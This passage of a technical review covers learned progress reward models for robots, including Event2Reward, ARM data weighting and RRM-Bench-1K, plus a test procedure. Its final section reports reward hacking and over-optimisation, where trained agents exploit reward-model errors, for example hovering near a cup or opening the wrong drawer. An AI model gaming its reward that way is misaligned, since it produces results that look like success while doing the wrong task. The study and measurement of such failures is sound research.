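These are success rates near the end of the agent's training, which lasted at most 1.2 million steps on LIBERO-10 and 200,000 on the other suites. On average, Event2Reward beat the sparse reward by 18 percentage points. Its lead over the best alternative was between 2.3 and 4.5 standard errors on the first three suites, but only about 1.5 on LIBERO-10, where Robometer's results varied widely between runs. As in the earlier comparison of labels, the standard errors don't include chance variation from training the reward model.

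Robometer did worse than the sparse reward on two suites. A poor potential can slow an agent's learning, and 200,000 steps may not be enough for it to recover. Event2Reward's lead may partly reflect faster learning. On the Object suite, its agent reached 60% success after about 160,000 steps, compared with 199,000 for Robometer's. With 300,000 steps, the Event2Reward agent's success rate rose to 84.6%, so the agents in the table had not finished learning.

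The table compares complete systems, which differ in more than their labels. Event2Reward and Robometer both adapted to each suite with the same 200 recordings, but Robo-Dopamine received only one demonstration per task. Event2Reward also started from a newer vision-language model and was pretrained partly on about 15,000 hours of private videos of people handling objects. The earlier experiment that varied only the supervision is better evidence that event labels help.

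Another experiment suggests that the large annotated collection helped less than its size might imply. On the Object suite, Nie and colleagues skipped the training stage that uses the collection but still adapted the model to the target tasks with the same 200 recordings.

| Recordings for adaptation | Success without the collection | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| 40 | 64.5% | 67.0% |

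Even without the collection, Event2Reward beat Robometer by almost ten points. With 200 recordings, adding the collection raised average success throughout training by 3.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.5 to 9.2, so the gain could be chance. Most of the lead over Robometer on this suite must therefore come from something else, such as the pretraining, the newer starting model, or the event labels in the 200 recordings. For a developer with a few target tasks, labelling a small number of recordings of those tasks may well be the better use of effort.

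### Event2Reward on real robots

Nie and colleagues then trained robots on six physical tasks, with 30 minutes of practice for each. Three of the tasks were inserting a plug, a memory module and an Ethernet connector, which the agents learned with the help of 20 stored demonstrations. The other three were stacking bowls, pressing buttons in order and putting vegetables on a plate. For these, the researchers kept π₀, an earlier version of π₀.₅, frozen and trained a small policy to choose the noise from which π₀ generates its actions.

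| Reward | Insertion tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Event2Reward had the highest success rate on five tasks and tied with Robometer on stacking bowls. Its advantage was largest where the robot has to make precise contact, and where the robot may otherwise go a long time before its first success.

Each figure averages three tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 test attempts after each run. That makes 180 attempts per figure, but they come from only nine independent runs. A person judged whether each attempt succeeded, and the paper doesn't report whether that person knew which reward the robot had trained on. A fully inserted plug is easy to recognise, so I doubt this changed the result much.

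The 30 minutes include resetting the scene and computing the reward, so a slow reward model could leave the robot less time to practice. This time limit is a sensible way to compare systems for practical use, but it is less useful for measuring reward quality, because speed and accuracy both affect the outcome.

Event2Reward and Robometer adapted to each task with five clean successes and five flawed recordings. The extra labelling, which marked events in the flawed recordings, took a person about one minute. In an additional test on the plug, the robot reached ten consecutive successes after 15 minutes with Event2Reward and about 45 minutes with the sparse reward. The test had only one run per reward, so the threefold speedup is uncertain.

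### Choosing which actions to imitate

A developer can use a progress model without letting the agent practise. *ARM* trains a policy by behavioural cloning but gives more weight to recorded actions that led to progress. The recordings include 809 expert demonstrations of towel folding and 163 episodes in which a person corrected the robot's errors.

The policy predicts 32 actions at a time. For a chunk that starts at time $t$, the gain is

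$$\Delta G_t = (P_{t+32} - P_t)\,\frac{L}{\bar L}$$

where $P$ is the reconstructed progress, $L$ is the length of the episode, and $\bar L$ is the average length. Progress has to rise from 0 to 1 in every successful episode, so it rises faster in a short one. The factor $L/\bar L$ removes this difference. For example, progress rises by an average of 0.02 per second in a 50-second episode and 0.01 in a 100-second one. If the average length is 75 seconds, both become 0.013 after scaling. The weights therefore favour the productive parts of an episode, but they don't favour a fast demonstration over a slow one.

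The method turns each gain into a weight between 0 and 1, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gains in the batch:

$$w = \text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{\Delta G - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Clamping sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Training then minimises the average of $-w \ln \pi(a \mid s)$ over the data, so a chunk with a weight of 0 has no influence.

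The paper's list of settings gives a different rule, with a weight of 1 for gains above 0.01 and 0 for gains of zero or less. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.02, the two rules produce quite different weights:

| Gain | Weight from the formula | Weight from the listed settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.125 | 0 |

The policy still learns to imitate some idling and mild setbacks under the formula, but under the thresholds it learns nothing from them. Anyone reproducing the method would need to know which rule produced the published results.

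The difference also matters for necessary steps back, such as adjusting the towel's edge, which the model labelled as regress. A weight of 0 would remove the adjustment from the training data, even though the policy may need to learn it. The high success rate suggests that this wasn't a serious problem for towels, perhaps because many chunks also include the progress that follows the adjustment.

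All the policies in the comparison started from GR00T-N1.5, a pretrained robot model with three billion parameters. To succeed, the robot had to take one towel from a pile, fold it, and put it in a box within 120 seconds.

| Progress model | How it weights the data | Success | Towels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All actions equally | 62.1% | 18 |
| SARM | SARM's method | 78.5% | 24 |
| ARM | SARM's method | 92.3% | Not reported |
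| ARM | The new gain-based method | 99.4% | 32 |

Replacing SARM with ARM, with the same weighting method, raised success by 13.8 points. This comparison measures the effect of the whole progress model, not the three-way labels alone, because ARM also has a different network design. Changing only the weighting method added another 7.1 points. The final policy scored 3.6 for fold neatness on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.2 for ordinary cloning.

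The paper doesn't give the number of test attempts. A success rate of 99.4% would require at least 154, which is a respectable number if every policy was tested that many times. But the paper doesn't report separate training runs or a second task, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to other work.

Weighted imitation also uses progress in a more limited way than reinforcement learning does. It can combine the best parts of existing recordings into a policy that succeeds more often than ordinary cloning, but it can't discover an action that nobody recorded. Its advantages are that the robot needs no practice during training, and that an error in the progress model can only make the robot imitate the wrong parts of the recordings.

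## Testing whether the signal follows the task

A developer should check whether a progress reward model follows the task before using it to train an agent. The usual test measures how closely the model's scores agree with the order of frames in videos of successful episodes. The result, called value-order correlation (VOC), is 1 if every later frame scores higher than every earlier one, and close to 0 if the scores are unrelated to the order. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026), for example, reports a VOC of 0.97 for its own reward and 0.69 for Robo-Dopamine on a window-locking task, and presents such results as a sign of a higher-quality reward signal.

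Liang and colleagues scored videos by elapsed time alone and got a perfect VOC of 1.000, higher than that of any model they tested.

An accurate model can even do worse than the clock. Suppose a robot drops a cup halfway through a task, picks it up again and finishes. Correct scores at seven moments might be $(0,\ 0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.8,\ 1.0)$. The third score ranks two places too high for its position in time, and the next two each rank one place too low, so the rank correlation is

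$$1 - \frac{6\,(2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)}{7\,(7^2 - 1)} \approx 0.89$$

Wang and colleagues also object that VOC can penalise a model for correctly lowering its score during a mistake. Using only videos of successful attempts without mistakes removes the penalty, but time and progress rise together in those videos, so the test can't show which of the two the score follows.

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, show how much a model can get wrong despite a high VOC. They recorded a robot arm on four tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a towel, and annotators marked each moment when a person controlling the robot began to correct a mistake. A good model should score that moment lower than those before the mistake and those after the recovery. The row for elapsed time in the table follows from the definitions.

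| Source of the scores | VOC on clean successes | Higher before the mistake | Higher after the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.000 | 0% | 100% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 8.6% | 82.8% |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 29.6% | 85.4% |
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 32.9% | 91.7% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 74.0% | 96.7% |

Robometer behaves much like the clock here. Its score nearly always kept rising as the mistake happened, so it did far worse than chance on the first comparison. The second comparison is easy for any score that rises with time, so passing it alone is little evidence that a score follows the task.

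Qin and colleagues trained ReTVL, the model they propose, on the same kind of retry marks used in this test, which partly explains its lead. But the lead seems to have practical value. When they used the scores to decide which recorded actions a robot should imitate, the robot's success rate averaged 80% with ReTVL, 63% with RECAP-Value and 41% with no weighting, over 20 trials per task.

VOC is still worth computing, because a model whose scores fluctuate during a smooth demonstration is unlikely to score a messy one accurately. Among the seven general-purpose vision-language models that Liang and colleagues tested, those with a higher VOC tended to detect lost progress better, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Among 18 specialised reward models, the correlation was only 0.38.

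### Labels that can go down

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to test reward models on videos where later moments don't always show more progress on the task. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of real robot, controlled by learned policies as they attempt 52 tasks, and the failures are unstaged. Many videos show the same run from different cameras or pair it with a narrower instruction. The published counts imply fewer than 220 separate runs, so the benchmark contains far fewer independent mistakes than 1,117 separate runs would.

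For each task, annotators write down the conditions that earn credit and whether each must stay true to keep it. For example, a robot that puts a book on a shelf loses the credit if the book falls off, but it keeps the credit for pressing a button after it moves on. The annotators then go through each run frame by frame and mark completions, failed attempts, losses and retries. A program turns these marks into a task-state score over time.

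In one run, a robot has to put books back on a shelf. It meets two of the four required conditions, then sweeps the shelf off the table at 19.6 seconds. The task-state score drops to 0. A second score, which adds up completed actions without checking whether their results still hold, ends at 0.25.

The program also gives temporary credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. Of the benchmark's 1,702 falls in task state, 863 come at the end of a failed attempt. A model that raises its score only after a successful grasp has no credit to withdraw when a grasp fails, but the benchmark counts its unchanged score as a miss. Poor results on falls therefore don't always mean that a model failed to detect real damage.

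Of the remaining falls, 704 follow a drop or a failed release, 54 follow a placement in the wrong location, and 15 follow an action that had no effect. Only 66 follow the loss of something the robot had achieved, and these come from seven runs.

### Why accuracy looks high

The direction test compares the model's score with the task state once per second. It covers 17,381 transitions in which the task state changes, and the state rises in 90.2% of them. The approximate counts for Robometer, worked out from its published rates, are:

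| | Score rises | Score falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task state rises | 13,650 | 2,030 | 15,680 |
| Task state falls | 1,250 | 450 | 1,700 |

Robometer is right on 14,100 of 17,380 transitions, or 81%. A baseline that always predicts "rising" is right on 90%, more than any of the 27 evaluators in the study, even though it never detects a fall.

Separate measures for falls avoid this problem. Recall is the share of real falls that the model detects, here 450 of 1,700, or 26%. Precision is the share of reported falls that are real, 450 of 2,480, or 18%. The F1 score combines them:

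$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.21$$

Liang and colleagues also compute Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. Always answering "rising" scores 0.474, higher than 9 of the 18 specialised models tested on a single camera view.

Another useful control is a predictor that always outputs "falling". It detects every fall, but its precision is 9.8%, so its F1 on falls is 0.178. Robometer's F1 of 0.214 is only slightly better.

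F1 also depends on how common falls are. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces RoboPulse, a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of moments with about as many falls as rises. If Robometer detected the same share of falls and mistook the same share of rises for falls on a balanced set, its precision on falls would increase from 18% to 67% and its F1 from 0.21 to 0.38. Its accuracy would drop to 57%, but always answering "rising" would get only 50%. A balanced test makes such guessing easier to spot, but we can learn how many false alarms to expect in use from a test with a natural mix of transitions.

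Results also depend on how a benchmark processes the model's scores. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) introduces RoboPulse++, which tests the direction of progress over annotated intervals. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboPulse++ smooths the scores and drops steps near the edges of intervals. RRM-Bench-1K does neither, which probably makes it harder, so F1 scores from the two aren't comparable.

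### How 27 evaluators did

The evaluators include 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models and a decision model that chooses between fixed answers. Liang and colleagues queried the general-purpose models in two ways. In the pairwise method, the model receives two neighbouring observations and must answer +1 or −1. In the sequence method, it receives the whole video at one frame per second and gives each frame a completion score from 0 to 100.

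| Evaluator | Rises: precision | Rises: recall | Falls: precision | Falls: recall | Falls: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "rising" | 90.2% | 100% | None reported | 0% | 0 |
| Always "falling" | None reported | 0% | 9.8% | 100% | 0.178 |
| RoboReward-4B | 93.7% | 26.3% | 20.9% | 4.4% | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 91.6% | 87.1% | 18.1% | 26.3% | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 93.0% | 74.8% | 17.2% | 47.2% | 0.252 |
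| VLAC-Cut | 92.2% | 91.6% | 27.6% | 26.8% | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs | 92.9% | 92.0% | 32.6% | 35.5% | 0.340 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequences | 96.9% | 59.8% | 73.6% | 24.4% | 0.366 |

No model here detects even half of the falls. GPT-6.1 Sol has similar F1 scores with sequences and with pairs, but the two signals are very different. With sequences, nearly three quarters of the falls it reports are real, but it misses three quarters of actual falls. With pairs, it detects more falls, but two thirds of its reports are false alarms.

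The models fail in different ways. RoboReward grades an episode from 1 to 5, and its grade stays the same on 73% of the transitions. The scores of most specialised models fluctuate instead, and the median model's score falls on a quarter of the transitions in which the task is advancing.

If the agent's reward is the change in score, brief errors nearly cancel, so missing a real drop in progress will often do more harm than a short false alarm. Frequent false alarms still add noise.

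The direction test ignores the size of each change, so a fall of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. This matters because a model can get the direction right while its scores barely move, as often happened with the earlier model that Nie and colleagues trained on event relations alone. The test also doesn't account for differences in how models sample the video. Robometer scores eight frames per video, and Liang and colleagues interpolate between them. The median video has 15 frames at one per second, so a brief setback can easily fall between two of Robometer's frames.

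There is some evidence that the models' scores track elapsed time more closely than task state. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated better with elapsed time than with task state on most of the 131 runs in which the robot lost ground or didn't finish. But the median gap between the two correlations was no more than 0.05 for every evaluator, so the lean towards time is slight and doesn't prove that the models track only elapsed time.

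### Motion without effect, and the wrong basket

Natural recordings contain few of the cases that best distinguish real progress from apparent progress, so Liang and colleagues collected such cases into four sets of contrasts. The first set contrasts actions that work with actions that only look right, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In one video, a robot makes the motion of watering a plant but pours no water on it, and the can later tips over. Six of the nine models plotted for this run, including Claude Opus 5.5, gave the same or a higher progress score after the failed watering.

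The second set covers errors such as using the wrong object, choosing the wrong destination, and doing steps out of order. These errors are hard to detect because every movement can look competent. When a robot released a product into the wrong basket, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full completion.

A model that reports falls at random half the time will detect about half of every kind of mistake, so Liang and colleagues compare recall for each cause with how often the model reports a fall anywhere. For drops and failed releases, every general-purpose model's recall was 10 to 36 percentage points above its usual reporting rate. For placements in the wrong location, none exceeded that rate by more than 4 points. Robometer exceeded its own by 19 points, though there are only 54 falls of this kind.

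A fall to the floor is visible without knowing the instruction, but recognizing that an object is in the wrong basket requires knowing what was asked. An agent that responds to arbitrary requests, as in the Playhouse, depends on this distinction, so a tester should check directly whether scores depend on the instruction. The tester can score the same video under the full instruction and a narrower one. In 322 comparisons, the robot had completed the narrower task but not the full one. Given the whole video, the general-purpose models correctly gave the narrower task more credit in 68% to 90% of cases, while the four Robo-Dopamine models did so in 29% to 38%.

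### Achievements that don't last

The third set contrasts results that persist with those the robot later undoes. Models do better here than on wrong placements. Robometer detected 55% of the 66 losses, about 40 points above its usual rate of reporting falls. VLAC-Cut detected only 15%, although it has the higher F1 over all falls. A developer who mainly cares about detecting losses might therefore prefer Robometer, but the comparison uses only seven runs, so collecting more examples first would be sensible.

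The fallen bookshelf shows the same split between models. Five of the nine models in that plot had outputs that dropped to 0.05 or below when the bookshelf fell. Flora-Rewarder's output stayed near 0.5, and VLAC-Cut's ended higher than before. Both models have a much higher VOC than Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B, whose output did drop.

### When the camera misses the important part

In the last set, the decisive evidence is hidden from the camera. Annotators rated 715 of the videos as showing enough to judge the task, 374 as showing part of what is needed, and 28 as showing too little. For most of the poorer views, another camera recorded the same run clearly, so the tester can score both videos against the same task state with only the view differing. Macro-F1 was lower on the poorer view for 24 of 26 evaluators.

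None of the evaluators could report that the view was insufficient. In one successful run, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer. A low score is reasonable if the model hasn't seen the placement, but an agent that receives only the score can't tell whether the robot failed or the view was insufficient.

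On 22 videos that show nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress on 55% to 99% of transitions when they compared pairs. When they were given whole sequences, their scores stayed almost constant. The direction test marks a constant score as wrong because the hidden task is changing, but a constant score is the better response because the task is out of view. A tester should score these videos separately and count either "cannot tell" or no change as correct.

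More cameras can help a lot. When GPT-6.1 Sol received three synchronised views for 205 recordings, its F1 on falls with paired observations rose from 0.348 to 0.514, a gain larger than its lead over VLAC-Cut on the full benchmark. All four Robo-Dopamine models also improved, but Flora-Rewarder didn't. In a smaller test of seven specialised models, swapping which camera came first changed the predicted directions more often than running the same input again.

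### Picking the best episode is a different skill

To pick the best of several attempts or discard failures from a dataset, a developer needs only the progress model's final score for each episode, and these scores have to rank the episodes correctly. Liang and colleagues measure this ranking with Kendall's $\tau_a$, the share of episode pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The clock scores zero because it gives every episode the same final value.

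In 28 tasks, the researchers also checked whether the run with the highest final score was the most complete. It was in 85% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random choice. When they used final scores to keep only the top 10% of runs, 100% of the runs kept with Robometer and 93% of those kept with RoboReward had completed the task, compared with 47% of runs selected at random.

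RoboReward is thus one of the best filters but the worst specialised model at detecting falls. VLAC-Cut detects falls best among the specialised models on a single view, but it filters poorly. On 34 failed runs with an ineffective action or a broken constraint, it gave half of them a final score as high as a typical success, compared with 3% for Flora-Rewarder.

A model can recognise a finished task and still reward the steps towards it poorly, because recognising the finish may require only the last few frames, while rewarding every step depends on all the moments in between. The reverse can also happen, because a network trained only on pairs from the same episode has no shared zero point for ranking separate episodes.

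Liang and colleagues conclude that no evaluator in their study is yet good enough for dense rewards. This is consistent with the earlier experiments in which robots learned faster from learned progress, because Nie and colleagues adapted their models to the target tasks and used progress only for shaping, alongside a separate reward for success. The standard is much stricter for a score that must define the task by itself.

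### Errors followed by recovery

Recordings of a robot making a mistake and recovering are an especially useful test, because the correct score falls and then rises within one successful episode. Wang and colleagues test REMORA, their progress model with a memory, on such recordings. They set target scores that decline during annotated mistakes, then measure the average absolute error between REMORA's scores and the targets. They also compute the scores' rank correlation with the targets instead of with time.

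On a task of scanning and storing medicine bottles, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for SARM trained on the same targets. SARM had the higher rank correlation, 0.978 against 0.959, so neither model was clearly better. Neither measure isolates performance on the frames that show mistakes. Those frames make up only about 3% of the annotated frames in this task, so a model could miss every mistake and still have a low average error.

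REMORA has a larger advantage on a third measure, which compares how sharply the slopes of the score and the target change from frame to frame. Its error is about a third of SARM's. But the target consists of long straight stretches with a few corners, so a low error mostly reflects smoothness, and a score that just rose steadily with time would do almost perfectly.

The choice of test recordings can hide a real improvement. On the bottle task, 25 of the 120 test episodes contain a mistake. REMORA's rule of choosing the peak nearest its previous estimate reduced the average error there to 3.3 points, from 6.0 with the median of the predicted distribution. The rule gave no benefit on a parcel task, but only one of the 196 test episodes contained a mistake. All the episodes in both tasks end in success, so neither test measures how the score changes when a robot never recovers from a mistake.

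*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* measures recovery by dividing the largest later rise by the largest fall. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and then climbs to 0.5, the robot has recovered 75% of the loss. The toolkit uses this ratio to assess robots, with Robo-Dopamine as its default source of scores. Errors in those scores affect the ratio. If the model misses a drop, there is no recovery to measure, and noise in its scores can be mistaken for a setback and a recovery. To test the model instead of the robot, a developer can also compute the ratio from the human labels and compare the two.

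### A test procedure

The following order puts the cheap tests first and leaves those that need more labelling until later.

1. **Decide how the score will be used.** For selecting finished episodes, test the final ranking. For rewards at each step, test the direction and size of changes. Set a stricter standard if there will be no separate reward for success.
2. **Fix the whole setup.** Choose the model version, prompt, frame rate, cameras and any smoothing before looking at the results. Changing the query from sequences to pairs raised the Macro-F1 of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 0.564 to 0.621, so a new prompt or query style calls for a new test.
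3. **Collect recordings that contain setbacks.** Include failures by the agent that will train on the score, as well as stalls, retries and clean successes. Have people mark when the task state changes and why, and whether the camera shows it. Keep these recordings out of the model's training data.
4. **Run the controls on the same recordings.** Score them by elapsed time, by always answering "rising" and by always answering "falling". If the model barely beats these on falls, its accuracy on rises won't make up for it.
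5. **Check clean successes and stalls.** The score should rise over a clean success with few false falls, and stay nearly level when nothing happens. Any movement during a stall should be much smaller than the jumps at clear events.
6. **Report precision and recall for falls, by cause.** Compare the recall for each cause with how often the model reports a fall anywhere. About 100 independent falls are enough to estimate recall to within 10 percentage points. Several falls from the same run count for less, and a rare cause may need recordings made for the purpose.
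7. **Test matched cases.** Compare an effective action with an empty imitation of it, the right destination with the wrong one, and a lasting result with one that the robot undoes. Then score the same run under a different instruction.
8. **Compare three moments around each recovered mistake.** The score should be lower during the mistake than before it or after the recovery. If the robot has only regained what it lost, the scores before and after should also be about equal. A clock fails this last comparison, and so does a model that would reward an agent for dropping and picking up the same cup.
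9. **Hide the decisive view.** Score the same run from a good camera and a poor one, and include some views that show nothing of the task. If the score keeps rising on those, add a camera or withhold the reward whenever the task is out of sight.

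## Reward hacking and over-optimisation

A reward model can pass every test on recorded episodes and still mislead an agent, because training changes the behaviour the model has to score. At first, the agent's episodes resemble the ones people labelled. Each update then makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even when the high score is a mistake. After enough updates, the agent spends much of its time in situations that were rare or absent in the labelled recordings, where nobody has checked the scores.

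An agent can exploit a reward model's mistakes through ordinary trial and error, without understanding the model. If a hand hovering near a cup scores as highly as a hand holding it, and hovering is easier, the agent will learn to hover. This is reward hacking, as is repeatedly picking up and dropping the same cup. Over-optimisation refers to the effect on results, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which raising the learned reward lowers the true one.

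### Labels from early in training

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The resulting reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents trained on it did poorly. In the video game *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so volleys continued indefinitely. Presumably the early clips showed an untrained agent that missed most balls and rarely scored, so the labels mostly concerned missed balls.

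Their usual method kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps so far. Each doubling of the training time therefore added about the same number of new labels.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also spread their labels over training, with 500 at the start and up to 6,300 later. Their agents began by imitating an expert. This worked well on most of the nine games, but in *Private Eye* the comparisons seriously damaged the agent's performance, except in a version with extra labels that ranked clips of the expert above clips of the early agent. Most of these runs used a program that compared clips by the game's real score, so careless annotators don't explain the damage. Fresh labels on new behaviour are therefore not always enough.

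### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because they have to assess the true reward repeatedly during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a large "gold" reward model for language-model responses. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and measured the true reward with the gold model.

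The gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how fast errors erode it. The slope of this curve is $a - b - b\ln d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is about 20. It returns to its starting value at a divergence of about 148, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training.

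They also tried choosing the best of $n$ responses by the learned reward, which gave the curve $d(a - bd)$, with different constants. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. Enlarging the policy had little effect on over-optimisation, since the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with six billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

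*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the curve's rise and fall is better established than its exact formula.

Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then rises by a fixed share of any rise in the learned reward:

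$$\frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the true reward, the true reward rises by 80% of each apparent gain. The agent improves less than it appears to, but it never gets worse. The true reward falls only if there is a different kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the labelled behaviour.

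These experiments used single responses from language models, so the curves don't show how much a robot can safely be trained on a progress reward.

### The wrong drawer

A developer who regularly measures true success could stop near the peak of such a curve. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that this precaution would miss, because success kept rising as the failure became more common.

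The simulated robot had to open the middle of three drawers, with the upper drawer already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

The robot first learned from 167 demonstrations. It then practised with reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 episodes. At the end of each episode, Robometer estimated the probability of success, and this estimate was the robot's only reward. In control runs, the reward was instead the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. Before reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

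| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success estimate | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Robometer, published recipe | 3 | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The last change has a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points, so it is consistent with no change. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every Robometer run and by at most 4.1 in every control run. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. All runs used the same task, starting policy and learning algorithm, which is strong evidence that the reward caused the difference.

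Of these rewards, the published recipe is the most relevant to progress models. At each step, it gives the robot a penalty of 1 and adds Robometer's progress estimate, which is between 0 and 1. The penalties stop once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer episodes, the estimate passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It also did so earlier in the failures, at step 236 on average compared with step 295, so the robot usually received fewer penalties when it chose the wrong drawer. The frequent rewards for progress did not correct the mistake.

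Luo and colleagues then tested the policies on a physical robot without further training, with 120 attempts per row.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each of the last two rows combines three training runs. The gap of 14.2 points in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0, so its size is uncertain, but the problem clearly also occurs outside the simulator.

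### Why Robometer looked accurate

Before training, a developer would probably check whether Robometer gives successes higher scores than failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the initial policy's episodes it was 0.850, which looks good, but it was only 0.539, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

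The first figure hides the second because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 mostly showed little progress. The AUROC against this larger group was 0.914, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

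Robometer could recognise that the task was to open a drawer but not which drawer. Episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer averaged a score of 0.68 under the correct instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", the average rose to 0.75, although those episodes were now failures. Under "pick up the cup", it fell to 0.01. Artificial negatives made by swapping in an instruction from another task would also miss the distinction between drawers.

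### How training reweights outcomes

A short derivation explains how a reward model that slightly prefers successes can still make a failure more common. Let $q_c$ be the share of episodes that end in outcome $c$ before training, $p_c$ the share afterwards, and $r_c$ the outcome's score. Suppose that training maximises the average score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

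$$\sum_c p_c\,r_c - \beta\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes moving away more expensive. At the best set of shares, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the total. That requires $r_c - \beta\ln(p_c/q_c)$ to have the same value for every outcome. Solving for $p_c$ gives

$$p_c = \frac{q_c\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_k q_k\,e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

so an outcome's new frequency is proportional to its old one times $e^{r_c/\beta}$. The following example uses the starting rates from the drawer task, made-up scores and $\beta = 0.5$.

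| Outcome | Share before | Score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.852 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.632 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 41% |

Opening the wrong drawer scores lower than success, yet its share rises by 11 points. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common whenever its score exceeds the average over all episodes, here 0.38. Opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both score far above that average, which is low because most attempts barely moved anything. Robometer's real averages follow the same pattern, at 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall.

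Weakening the penalty makes the order of the top two scores matter more. The next table also shows what happens if the wrong drawer scores 0.85 instead of 0.75.

| $\beta$ | Success, wrong drawer scores 0.75 | Wrong drawer | Success, wrong drawer scores 0.85 | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 32% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 35% | 44% | 47% |
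| 0.1 | 66% | 33% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

If the reward model scores the wrong drawer slightly below success, very strong optimisation eventually removes the failure, though training may stop long before then. If it scores the wrong drawer slightly above success, the success rate rises at first and then collapses, as in classic over-optimisation.

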